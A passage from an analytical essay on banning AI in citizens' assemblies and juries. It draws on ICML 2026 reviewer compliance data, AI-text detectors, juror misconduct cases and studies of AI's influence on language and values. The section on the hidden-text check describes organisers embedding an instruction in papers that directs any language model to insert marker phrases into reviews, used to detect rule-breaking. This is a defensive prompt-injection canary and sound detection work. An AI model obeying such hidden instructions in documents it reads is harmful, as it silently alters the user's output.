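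Organisers could correct for this by asking about attitudes to AI at registration and balancing the group accordingly, if enough people wary of AI registered. They could also promise human facilitators and limit AI to translation. The survey doesn't show that a full ban would improve recruitment, since it compared AI with humans for the organisers' tasks and didn't cover how people would feel about giving up their own chatbots. A ban might deter people who need a translation app to follow the discussion.

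### What it would cost to replace AI

The hours and minutes for information and self-understanding in this table are the illustrative estimates given above, and the cost per member is for the EU panel.

| Kind of help | Best evidence | Human substitute and its price |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Mowbray's small test for the University of Bath blog: useful summaries, invented sources, no error rate | More time with experts, and a research desk that needs about 125 hours to answer 250 questions |
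| Argument and common ground | The 2024 trial by Tessler and colleagues: groups preferred the machine's statement to an amateur mediator's 56% of the time | A trained mediator who revises drafts after criticism, taking minutes over each instead of seconds |
| Self-understanding | The experiment by Revel and her coauthors: discussion scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than after writing alone, with no test of whether people understood their values better | Interviews in pairs, which take about 14 minutes but remain untested against the chatbot |
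| Access across languages | The Esch assembly, as Anton and Thielen describe it: AI carried results between tables, with no comparison group | Interpreters, at up to about €5,000 a member for 24 languages, plus note-takers and translators for written work |

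## Whether participants obey a ban on AI

An assembly that bans AI has to pay for interpreters and research desks even if some of its members keep using chatbots at home. No assembly appears to have tried a full ban, so the best evidence on whether people would obey one comes from scientific peer review.

### A trial with thousands of judges

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is one of the largest in its field. For the 2026 meeting, 17,886 reviewers assessed 24,661 papers. Like assembly members, they weighed evidence, discussed it with others and made recommendations that mattered to people outside the group, though the reviewers did most of this alone.

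The organisers had banned language models outright in 2025. Reviewers disagreed about the ban, so in 2026 the organisers set two rules. The conservative rule banned all use except inadvertent use through tools such as web search and spelling checkers. The permissive rule let reviewers use a model to understand a paper or related work and to polish their own text. They could not ask it for a paper's strengths and weaknesses, questions for the authors, or an outline of the review.

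*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that authors insisted on the ban for 29.4% of main-track papers and accepted either rule for the rest. Authors who insisted on the ban also had to be willing to obey it when they reviewed other people's papers. Of the 16,824 reviewers whom the organisers asked in advance, 16.2% preferred the ban, 33.9% preferred the permissive rule and 49.9% would work under either. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' own account, stresses that the reviewers under the ban had explicitly agreed to it. Obedience would probably be harder to secure in an assembly, because some members would accept the ban reluctantly.

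The organisers ran two lotteries among authors and reviewers who had no objection to either rule. In the first, they moved 1,686 of the authors' 16,877 papers to the ban. Only reviewers under the ban assessed those papers, while the other papers could have reviewers under either rule. In the second, they assigned 1,008 reviewers to the ban and 912 to the permissive rule. They then compared the two groups' reviews of the same 940 papers, so that differences in paper quality could not affect the result.

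The choice of rule made almost no difference to the outcomes. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers moved to the ban and 26.5% of the others. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale, and reviewers' confidence averaged 3.57 and 3.55 on a five-point scale. Reviews were about 7% longer for papers under the permissive rule, and 5.5% longer in the comparison of reviewers. The senior reviewers who oversaw each paper rated reviews of the permissive papers 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Adjusting for review length halved that gap, and the second lottery showed no gap in quality.

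These results are mildly reassuring to anyone who fears that a shared AI tool will push a whole group in one direction, because the permissive rule did not change average scores. But the lotteries compared two rules rather than AI use itself, and many people broke each rule.

### How non-compliance blurs the comparison

After the conference made its decisions, Kim and colleagues ran an anonymous survey of its reviewers and the people who oversaw them, and 1,486 replied. Of the 732 reviewers who said they had been under the ban, 165 (22.5%) admitted using a language model. Of the 425 under the permissive rule, 155 (36.5%) reported at least one forbidden use. About a quarter of the permissive group had used a model to brainstorm feedback or questions, and 14.8% had asked it to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses. People who acknowledged doubtful uses often blamed heavy workload, lack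 of time, or uncertainty about what the rule allowed. One suspected that a model had sometimes changed their final judgement.

The effect of AI is harder to detect when reviewers who are allowed to use it and reviewers who are banned from using it do so at similar rates. Suppose using AI makes a reviewer score papers 0.3 points higher. If everyone in the first group used it and nobody in the second did, the groups' average scores would differ by 0.3. If 90% of the first group and 20% of the second used it, the averages would differ by only 0.21.

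The difference in AI use between the two groups of ICML reviewers depends on how it is measured. In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive rule said they had used a model, 69 percentage points more than under the ban. Comparing the reviewers ruled out a gap in scores of more than about 0.07 points between the two rules. Dividing 0.07 by the 0.69 difference in reported use suggests that AI itself changed the average score by no more than about 0.1 points.

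The researchers also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It classed 48.2% of reviews by people randomly assigned to the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% under the permissive rule. If the true difference in AI use was only those 13 points, then by the same calculation AI use could change scores by up to about half a point, which could easily decide whether the conference accepts a paper. Both calculations are rough, because they assume that the rules affected scores only through AI use, and the survey figures include people who had chosen their rule. Still, Kim and colleagues are right that the ban changed behaviour, so the differences in outcomes were not small simply because everyone ignored it.

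### The hidden-text check

The organisers also looked for violations directly by hiding an instruction in the file of each paper under the ban for any language model to include two phrases in its review. They chose the phrases at random from a list of about 170,000, searched the reviews for them, and had a person check every match. This flagged 795 reviews by 506 people. The flagged reviews were about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 under the ban. The organisers removed them and rejected 497 papers by the 398 offenders who were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work.

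Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of the check making even one false accusation among all the reviews under the ban at 1 in 10,000. They also admit that the check was easy to evade and may have caught only the most careless violations.

The 1.5% is a share of reviews, while the 22.5% is a share of people. The 506 people flagged were between 4% and 5% of the reviewers under the ban. The check could find AI use only when the two phrases appeared in the review, whereas the survey counted any use, including asking a model to explain a difficult proof. When the organisers ran the same check on reviews under the permissive rule, it flagged only 2.9% of them, although nearly everyone surveyed under that rule said they had used a model.

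The survey's estimate that 22.5% broke the ban is probably too low. It excluded people the organisers had already caught, and adding them back would raise the share to about 26% if the respondents were typical of everyone else. Reviewers who had won the conference's top award for their work were also more likely to respond, but correcting for this raised the estimate only to 23.3%. Some rule-breakers may have lied or ignored the survey. Pangram flagged about half the reviews by people randomly assigned to the ban as at least partly written by AI, which is hard to reconcile with the survey's estimate.

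### What text detectors can and cannot enforce

Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested Pangram and four other detectors. They started with 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier, before chatbots could have helped write them. They had language models polish these reviews, expand their main points, or write new reviews of the same papers. The two best detectors were Pangram and GPTZero, both commercial. Pangram identified 98.3% of the reviews that AI had written without human input and wrongly flagged none of the purely human reviews. GPTZero identified 95.8% of the AI-written reviews and labelled 1% of the human reviews as AI.

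The detectors had more trouble with AI-polished reviews, which they should not flag under a rule that permits polishing but no other use. In the harder part of the test, with newer models and more varied instructions, Pangram labelled 3.1% of these reviews as AI-generated and GPTZero 3.4%. A large conference can receive 75,000 reviews. If reviewers had used AI only to polish, and had done so for every review, a 3% error rate would mean 2,250 false accusations.

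Under a total ban, using AI to polish a review is a violation, and detectors would miss some of these violations. Pangram would have passed 74.7% of the polished reviews as human, and GPTZero 10.5%. GPTZero would catch more of the polishing, but if it wrongly flagged 1% of 53,000 human-written reviews, it would produce 530 false accusations.

Reviewers can also break a polishing rule without meaning to. When Saha and colleagues asked models to improve the grammar and flow of a review, the models sometimes added new points, especially when they were also given the paper. The researchers conclude that nobody can currently enforce such rules. Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, is an author of this study, the trial and the organisers' statement, so the three are not independent, though an integrity chair has little reason to exaggerate how easily people get away with breaking the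 rules.

Detectors would be even less useful to an assembly, because members mostly talk. Organisers could scan worksheets, but a member who asks a chatbot between meetings which side is right, then repeats the answer in her own words at the next one, leaves no text to scan. Organisers could not rely on software to catch her under either the draft rule for partial exclusion or a total ban.

### If jurors behaved like reviewers

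Suppose each of 12 jurors independently had a 22.5% chance of breaking a ban on AI. The chance that all 12 obeyed it would be 0.775¹², or about 5%. For an assembly of 100 with the same individual risk, the chance would be practically zero. For an even chance of complete obedience, each person's risk of breaking the ban would have to be below 5.6% in the jury and below 0.7% in the assembly.

The jurors would not act independently. If one mentions using a chatbot and nobody objects, others may try it, so some juries would have several offenders, and the number with none would be higher than the calculation suggests. But there is little reason to think ICML reviewers are unusually disobedient. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study with 48,340 respondents in which roughly half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policy.

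Even a ban that many people break can be useful. In the earlier example of 100 members rating a reservoir, a chatbot that moved everyone half a point the wrong way raised the typical error of the group's average from 0.3 to 0.58. If only 22.5% of members used the chatbot and they did not sway the others, the average would shift by about 0.11 points and the typical error would be 0.32, so the ban would have prevented nearly all the added error. But the organisers could not honestly tell the public that the assembly was AI-free, and researchers could not treat it as a clean control group.

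### Juries

Jurors have less reason and less opportunity to use AI than ICML's reviewers. Among reviewers who used a model, the most common purpose was polishing their text (73.8%), followed by understanding the paper (66.5%). Jurors do not have to write a report, they have usually sworn an oath, and in court they sit beside people who would notice a phone. But they may still want help understanding the evidence, and most of them go home at night, where they could use AI unobserved by other jurors.

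Courts try to persuade jurors as well as command them. The Ninth Circuit's *1.15 Conduct of the Jury*, a model instruction for federal courts in the western United States, explains that it is unfair for jurors to do their own research because, unlike witnesses' sworn testimony, what they find has not been tested at trial. The instruction, which does not mention AI, warns that a violation could force the whole trial to start again. Its drafters advise judges to repeat a short version before the first recess and, as needed, before later ones.

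The instruction on jurors' conduct in the Third Circuit's *General Instructions for Civil Cases* (2026) doesn't name ChatGPT either, though it forbids "any other electronic tools" that might help a juror decide the case. A juror who thinks of research as searching the web might not realise that asking a chatbot counts, which is a good reason to name ChatGPT, as New Mexico's instruction does.

Jurors can face severe penalties for researching a case. In England and Wales, *The Criminal Procedure Rules* provide for written notice to jurors that doing so is an offence punishable by prison, a fine or both. A federal judge in New Jersey fined a juror more than $11,000 for internet research, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal juror’s internet research cost over $11K* (2021).

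Some people break the rules anyway. In June 2026, a court clerk told a Georgia judge that a prospective juror in a murder case had asked ChatGPT about it and shared the answer with others waiting for selection. The judge held the person in contempt, released the whole group and postponed the trial until November, according to Court TV's *Murder trial postponed after juror asks ChatGPT about the case* (2026). The same week, a Los Angeles judge declared a mistrial in a civil case after a juror did research online and told other jurors about it, according to Curcio's *Judge Declares Mistrial in Chris Brown Dog-Mauling Trial After Juror Misconduct* (2026). The report does not indicate that the juror used AI.

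In both cases the person had told others, so there were witnesses. A juror who kept quiet would be much harder to catch. According to the National Law Review, no court was known, as of June 2026, to have overturned a civil verdict because a juror used AI, though such use had probably gone undetected. A court that suspects a juror still has to find out which chatbot she used, what she asked, what the chatbot answered and whether that affected the verdict.

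People can also use investigations against dissenters. In Massachusetts, where jurors may not use phones during deliberations, 11 of 12 jurors in a 2026 murder trial wanted to find the defendant not criminally responsible. After the mistrial, her lawyer asked the judge to obtain the remaining juror's call and text records for the days of deliberation, according to *Lindsay Clancy's attorney asks judge to investigate the lone juror* (Casey, 2026). The allegation that he had used a phone is unproven. If an assembly banned AI, members one vote short of the required majority might similarly demand to see a holdout's phone.

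### Hotels, chapels and examination halls

A judge who doesn't trust jurors at home can sequester them, keeping them in a hotel while court officers control their contact with the outside world. In the Florida trial of George Zimmerman in 2013, six jurors and their alternates spent 22 nights in a hotel, at a cost of about $33,000. Sequestration works because somebody supervises every phone call and newspaper, but people tolerate it only for a limited time. The jury in O. J. Simpson's murder trial in 1995 was sequestered for 265 days. Ten jurors left before the end, and at one point most of the rest refused to go to court to protest the removal of guards they liked.

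The conclave that elected Pope Leo XIV in May 2025 was stricter and much shorter, lasting little more than a day. The 133 cardinals gave up their phones, and the Vatican switched off mobile signals in its territory. Support staff took an oath of secrecy and faced automatic excommunication if they broke it. The Vatican does not seem to have published the cost, but it already had a guesthouse, a police force and walls, and the voters regarded secrecy as a religious duty.

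However, the cardinals could still use their phones during the about two weeks before the conclave when they discussed the state of the Church and got to know one another. The isolation therefore protected the vote and the last conversations before it, but not most of the deliberation.

Examinations usually last a few hours, and supervising them costs little. The rules for British school examinations require at least one invigilator for every 30 candidates. At an assumed wage of £15 an hour, supervising a three-hour paper costs £1.50 per candidate. The rules also forbid candidates even to have a phone with them, so an invigilator who finds one doesn't have to prove that the candidate used it.

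During China's university entrance examinations in June 2025, several AI companies temporarily disabled features that answer questions from photographs. With over 13 million candidates, the examinations were important enough for the companies to cooperate. They would be unlikely to do the same for 100 residents discussing water shortages.

### An assembly over six weekends

An assembly could easily enforce a ban the way examination halls do while its members are together. Organisers could collect phones at the door and give families a number to ring in an emergency. Members who need a device to hear, read or translate would keep it, and staff could agree with them beforehand which software it may run.

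The rest of the week is harder to cover. Members who meet for seven hours a day over six consecutive weekends spend 84 hours in the room. A phone ban there would cover less than a tenth of the roughly 870 hours from the first Saturday morning to the last Sunday afternoon. The rest of the time, members are unsupervised at home with a long briefing pack.

Organisers could enforce the ban by holding the whole assembly in a hotel. At eight hours a day, 84 hours of meetings would take 11 days. If a room, meals and supervision cost €200 a night, ten nights for 100 people would cost €200,000, and organisers would also have to compensate members for lost earnings. Many parents, carers and self-employed people could not come even if they were compensated, so the assembly would be less representative.

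Isolating members only at the end, as the conclave does, would be cheaper. Two nights in a hotel for the final weekend would cost €40,000 on the same assumptions. This would stop members from consulting a persuasive chatbot the night before they vote, when isolation matters most. They could still rely on answers they had collected in earlier weeks, but those would at least have been discussed to some extent.

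Organisers can also make the rule easier to obey between weekends. ICML's reviewers often blamed their workload, so organisers could give members a shorter pack and somebody to ring with questions. The reviewers were also unsure what counted as a violation, so the rule should come with examples, such as whether members may read the AI summary at the top of a web search. Kim and colleagues recommend clearer guidance, shared norms and better incentives over strict rules that nobody can enforce. Even an unenforced rule can have some effect. Of the 609 ICML reviewers who explained why they had not used a model, 61.7% mentioned the policy.

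Punishment is less useful to an assembly than to ICML, which could reject an offender's own paper. Members are volunteers, and an organiser who expels one upsets the balance that the lottery was meant to achieve. An assembly could appoint reserve members who attend from the start, as courts do with alternate jurors. But it might do better to promise that nobody will be penalised for admitting a breach, and to ask all members anonymously after the final vote whether they broke the ban. Later organisers would then have the first compliance figure from an actual assembly.

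### Unequal compliance

If 22.5% of members broke the ban, a table of eight would include nearly two rule-breakers on average, and only 13% of tables would have none. Suppose two people at a table used a chatbot to explain an 80-page briefing pack. A third, who left school at 15, obeyed the ban and found the pack impenetrable. The two will seem better prepared, and the others may defer to them without knowing why. The third member would have benefited most from a chatbot's help, and she has to compete for attention with people who used one.

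The size of this advantage is uncertain. About three quarters of the ICML reviewers who used AI said it saved them time, and about as many said it improved their reviews, but the trial found little or no gain in quality from the permissive rule. Those reviewers were specialists reading papers in their own field. Assembly members start with much more unequal knowledge, so a chatbot's explanations could do more to help them follow the discussion.

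A ban also discourages the disclosure that Monti asks for, because it gives people a reason to hide where their claims come from. If AI is allowed, a member can say that a chatbot told her the reservoir would flood 40 farms, and someone else can check. Under a ban, she is more likely to present the number as her own knowledge, and the group is less likely to find out if it is wrong.

Some respondents to the ICML survey wanted to abandon restrictions for reasons like these, arguing that unenforceable ones "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". Others argued that any permitted use would gradually expand and that only a complete ban was defensible. Both sides can cite the trial, in which many people broke the ban and a larger share of the other group went beyond what the permissive rule allowed. When asked whether their preferred policy would change if people did not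 fully comply, 315 of the 723 who answered said no and only 29 said yes. The rest described the policy they wanted without saying whether it had changed. The most common theme in the answers was that any rule would be extremely difficult to enforce.

Another suggestion in the survey was that the conference provide its own chatbot, restricted to approved tasks, and keep a record of its use. For an assembly, this would be partial exclusion. The member who left school at 15 would get the same explanations as everyone else, and organisers could check the chatbot's answers for errors. But everyone would depend on one system, whose errors would not average out, and members might be reluctant to ask naive questions if staff could read them. A human research desk could also give everyone equal access to help and would be compatible with a full ban, but its staff would need to answer before members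 gave up waiting and asked a chatbot.

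## AI influence that a ban cannot reach

Suppose all 100 members of the assembly on water shortages obey a full ban on AI for six weekends. One of them, Ruth, is a school secretary who has used a chatbot most days for two years. She deletes the app and asks it nothing until after the vote. AI can still affect her recommendations through what she learned from it earlier, what she reads, the experts she hears and the people at her table.

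### Earlier conversations and the news

Most of what people ask chatbots has little to do with values. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which practical guidance was the largest category, at 28.8%. Relationships and personal reflection came up in only 1.9% of messages. So Ruth has probably never asked a chatbot what a city owes to farmers. But practical advice can also convey a view. If she asked last summer how to keep her garden alive in a drought, she may have learned from the answer to think of shortages as a matter of household thrift rather than leaking mains.

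*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) raises the concern that people mistake arguments introduced by a chatbot for their own clarified views, though it's hard to say how often this happens.

Few people rely on chatbots for news. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people surveyed worldwide used them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Weekly use was 17% in the youngest age group. Press Gazette reported no rise in the UK or the US. Only 1% of those surveyed worldwide called AI their main source. At the worldwide rates, about ten of the 100 members would get some news from a chatbot each week, and one would use AI as their main source. A third of people who use chatbots for news ask them whether a source is reliable, so a chatbot may also affect which newspapers they believe.

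Ruth reads her local paper, which may contain more AI-written text than a national one. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025 through the detector Pangram, two of whose staff co-wrote the study. Pangram classed 9.1% of the articles as partly or wholly AI-written. The share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. At three leading national papers, it flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of news articles. The researchers checked 200 flagged articles by hand and found that seven disclosed the use of AI.

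Someone who deliberates without AI will still find AI-generated text if she searches the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, after correcting for detection errors. The share was 11.6% on the best-connected sites and 27.5% on the most obscure, and it was lower on government sites than on commercial ones. These figures cover both old and new pages. Among newly published English-language articles, the AI share rose sharply at first and then held roughly steady from early 2025 to early 2026, according to research cited in the paper.

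AI-generated text also appears in official documents. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, flagged at least one paragraph as AI-generated in 15.5% of written statements to the UK Parliament in the first four months of 2026. The same method flagged 2.4% of statements from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so a small part of the 2026 figure is probably false alarms. In Sweden, the rate for parliamentary motions rose from 1.0% to 9.4%. None of the texts disclosed AI use.

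All these figures measure exposure. A text counts the same whether a minister's aide asked a model to tidy one paragraph or asked it what the policy should be. Nobody has measured how much such texts change their readers' minds.

### Witnesses and fellow members

The best figures on AI use by expert witnesses come from British courts. Bond Solon's *Expert Witness Survey 2025* (2025) had 525 respondents. According to the surveyors' professional body RICS, 20% of them had used AI in their work as expert witnesses, up from 9.3% a year earlier. If each of ten experts addressing the water assembly had a 20% chance of having used AI, the chance that none had would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The real chance is probably lower, because the survey is over a year old and court experts have more reason for caution than a professor giving a talk to residents.

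Some of this use leaves no trace in the text. One expert told the Law Society Gazette that they had used ChatGPT as "a debating board" to challenge their own opinions, and that it had written nothing. This may well have improved the evidence. A hydrologist who has tested her forecast against a chatbot's objections is likely to be better prepared for Ruth's questions. But if the chatbot never mentioned the possibility of two dry winters in a row, she may not have considered it.

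The other members bring habits as well as information. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people talked to a chatbot before discussing an issue with another person. When the chatbot had consistently agreed with them, they seemed to pick up its way of expressing agreement, but an opposing chatbot did not make people voice more disagreement. The type of chatbot also affected what people noticed about the person they talked to next. If most people at Ruth's table have spent two years with agreeable chatbots, they may be pleasant to talk to but slow to say that a proposal is bad.

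### Changed words and changed values

The clearest evidence that AI influences people even when they aren't using it concerns vocabulary. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 737,083 hours of unscripted podcasts. They estimated how often speakers would have used each of the words ChatGPT favoured if ChatGPT had not been released, based on words with similar earlier trends. In science and technology podcasts, speakers used "delve" about 44% more often than expected between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release.

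They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23% of the time. Only 3% had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

Saying "mug" doesn't change what anyone wants. The later decline of "delve" is also mildly reassuring. Its use in science podcasts eventually fell to 15% below the expected level. By then, people had learned to recognise it as a sign of AI, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. People can avoid an influence once they notice it, but a gradual change in how much Ruth's region thinks it owes farmers would be much harder to notice.

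AI writing assistance can change how people's opinions come across to others. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), British adults wrote paragraphs on political issues and then edited an AI version until it reflected their view. They left the AI's text untouched 77% of the time and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. Readers who didn't know which texts were AI-written thought the AI versions came from more confident people with more extreme opinions. The AI versions also made the writers seem more alike on 22 of 29 measures, including confidence. Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT nearly always distorted readers' impressions in the same direction.

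*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparently opposite effect. When 100 Americans wrote about whether money leads to happiness, heavy AI use was associated with nearly 70% more essays that took no side. The results may differ because Röttger's writers gave the model a rating, a list of reasons or a finished paragraph, so it had a position to sharpen, while Abdulhai's could simply ask for an essay. Abdulhai's writers also chose how much to rely on AI, and those with no strong view may have relied on it most.

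In another test, which avoids that problem, Abdulhai's team had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021. Even when told to correct only the grammar, the models changed the meaning and moved the essays in a common direction, while students' own revisions were smaller and more varied. *Reactive Writers* (2026) likewise found a narrower range of topics in essays that people wrote with AI suggestions, but its assistants' suggestions were slanted to be either positive or critical, and that slant alone would narrow the range.

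Using several chatbots may not restore the variety. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), models agreed with one another several times more than they agreed with people about which parts of a text to mark. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes how the loss of variety could reinforce itself, as models favour common patterns, users absorb them, and the patterns return to public discussion as human speech.

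The claim that uniform texts lead to uniform values is still mostly conjecture. A person can send an AI-polished letter without changing her beliefs. *Technohybridism* (2026) notes that most homogenisation studies cover single sessions or limited samples. The moral shifts in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* lasted two weeks, but the chatbot was instructed to produce them. No study here shows that everyday exposure to AI has changed a population's values.

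That is weak reassurance, because such a change would be hard to detect. Researchers could try to adapt the podcast method. From the moral questions that surveys have asked every year since before 2022, they could pick those on which chatbots' answers differ most from the public's. If opinion has since moved towards the chatbots' answers on those questions and not on the others, that would be a warning sign.

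### Whether exclusion comes too late

If Ruth's background knowledge, her newspaper and her expert witnesses all carry some AI influence, one could conclude that a ban is pointless, because the assembly would pay for interpreters and research desks and still not be free of AI. Enríquez and colleagues similarly write that "the choice is not between AI and no AI" but between AI built for good deliberation and AI built for engagement. However, they are discussing public debate as a whole, from which nobody could remove AI, and a room of 100 people is easier to control.

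Defenders of a ban can reply that it removes the influence that is interactive, personal and timed to the decision. The persuasion experiments support most of this. Conversations changed people's views more than written messages did, and most of the effect faded within a month, so a chat the night before the vote matters much more than one before the first session. Tailoring arguments to the listener added very little, but a chatbot's influence is also personal in that it is private. If the local paper gets the cost of a reservoir wrong, several participants will have read the article and one may know the correct figure. If a chatbot makes the same mistake in a private conversation, no other participant hears it and can correct it.

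In the earlier example of 100 members rating a reservoir, a chatbot's half-point push raised the typical error of the group's average from 0.3 to 0.58. If members stopped using the chatbot a month before the vote and 40% of the shift remained, roughly as in those experiments, the remaining shift would be 0.2 points. The typical error would then be √(0.3² + 0.2²), or about 0.36, so the ban would remove nearly four fifths of the added error. This estimate is optimistic because the 40% comes from single conversations. Opinions that Ruth formed over two years may fade more slowly, and AI-written news could keep renewing them.

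Courts face the same difficulty with jurors, who arrive with beliefs that a judge cannot remove. In *Irvin v. Dowd* (1961), the US Supreme Court held that jurors need not be ignorant of a case if they can set aside their impressions and decide on the evidence. Judges still sequester some juries, because outside information can do harm during a trial even if jurors' earlier exposure was tolerable. But the Court also overturned Irvin's conviction, because eight of the 12 jurors had thought him guilty before the trial began. Earlier influence matters more when it has pushed most of the group the same way, which is also the main worry about chatbots.

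Lawyers can question prospective jurors and remove some of them, but an assembly that turned away everyone who used AI would no longer represent the public. An assembly also has less reason than a court to screen people, because its members are supposed to bring their values with them. If a member's sense of fairness came partly from a chatbot, it also came partly from her parents and her school, and she is still entitled to vote according to it.

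That answer works less well for the long reflection, whose purpose is to find moral errors that nearly everyone shares. If a generation formed its values with the help of a few similar AI systems and then reflected without AI, it would still start from whatever errors those systems had spread. It might recover over several decades, but only if schools, newspapers and friends were also free of AI, which would require a ban across society as well as in the deliberation.

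### Outsiders who use AI

A ban binds the assembly but not the people trying to influence it. A water company could use AI to test its case on simulated residents and present only the version that worked best, or to send members 500 letters, each in a different voice. Enríquez and colleagues report that critics fear unlimited synthetic content will make real civic voices impossible to pick out. Fakery on this scale was possible before chatbots. In 2017, the US communications regulator received more than 22 million comments about internet rules, and New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Many were easy to spot because they repeated the same wording, but AI can word each comment differently.

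Members without AI would have to read all this themselves, but an assembly has more control over what it receives than a regulator that takes submissions from anyone. It can limit every organisation to five pages, accept testimony only from named people and make them answer questions without notes. The last rule would also help with ghostwritten evidence. A hydrologist presenting slides that a company's software wrote may sound convincing until a member asks how she got one of the numbers. In the Bond Solon survey, 14% of experts said they would accept instructions from a solicitor who insisted on supplying an AI-drafted report. The senior judge Mr Justice Waksman called such insistence "a gross breach of duty", according to the Law Society Gazette.

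Questioning can't help if others have already made the decision. Officials using AI might compare bids for a desalination plant and draft the contract in a few days. If the regional government signs it after the assembly's third weekend, the assembly will spend its remaining three weekends discussing a settled question. The government could promise beforehand to sign nothing until the assembly reports. But two countries negotiating over a shared river have no higher authority to enforce such a promise, and the side that deliberates without AI may be slower. Christiano proposed his AI guards partly to address this problem.

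A government can also ignore the result. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate met in 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT was released, so no member could have consulted a chatbot like it. President Macron had promised to pass on the convention's proposals "without filter", but he rejected three of the 149 soon after receiving them. In early 2021 the members gave the government's treatment of their work an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. A ban on AI would not have given them any more power. It might even give a reluctant minister an excuse to say that the members had refused to use the best available analysis.

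### What partial remedies would detect

Disclosure by witnesses is the easiest remedy, and English courts are considering a version of it. The Civil Justice Council's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), would have experts explain whether and how they had used AI, except for transcription and administrative tasks, according to Mondaq. Lawyers would have to declare that they had not used AI at all for witness statements at trial, as Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements* reports. An assembly could make the same distinction between experts and ordinary witnesses. A farmer describing a drought would speak in his own words, and a hydrologist would say what she had asked a chatbot and which of its suggestions she had rejected.

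This would reveal the AI use that witnesses remember and admit, but not the AI-written sources they relied on without knowing it. It might not make members much more sceptical either. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that 55.5% of shoppers chose a product that a chatbot was promoting, even though the chatbot labelled it as sponsored and the researchers had warned them. The label reduced the figure only slightly.

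The regional government could use a comparison group to estimate how much AI changes people's views during the assembly. It could invite 200 residents and randomly divide them into two assemblies of 100, with the same briefing pack, experts and facilitators, but allow chatbots in only one. Members of both would rate the options before the first session and again before the vote, and neither assembly would see the other's work until then. A gap between the two assemblies' final ratings would suggest the size of AI's effect.

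Comparing one pair of assemblies would reveal only large effects. If each average has a typical error of 0.3 points, the gap between them has a typical error of √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42, so a half-point gap could easily be chance. The two groups' reasons might be more useful than their ratings. If the group with AI learned that the reservoir would need a new power line, its members could tell the other group, which could question them and then vote again. The AI-free group would recover some of the information it had given up, and AI's influence on it would be visible.

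This design can't detect influence that the groups share. If two years of chatbot use had moved all 200 residents half a point, both averages would be off by the same amount and the gap between them would be zero. Organisers could test the effect of witnesses' AI use by recording two versions of an expert's talk, one prepared with AI and one without, and showing them to different tables. They could test the effect of members' own earlier use by asking a random half of them to give up AI for a month or two before the first session.

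Zhao and colleagues showed that a shorter break is feasible. They asked 306 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks, blocked 36 services in their browsers and offered an $80 bonus. Of the 263 who finished, 81% complied fully. Counting dropouts as failures lowers the figure to 70%. They had recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so a random group of residents would probably do worse.

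The researchers did not measure opinions, and their results suggest that a change of opinion would be hard to interpret. People who gave up AI saw more of other people and felt less lonely than a control group that gave it up for one day. In 7.7% of their written comments, they described turning to people for help or company that they would otherwise have sought from AI. If Ruth thought differently about farmers after a month without her chatbot, the cause might be the lack of a chatbot or her longer talks with her brother, who may have asked a chatbot himself.
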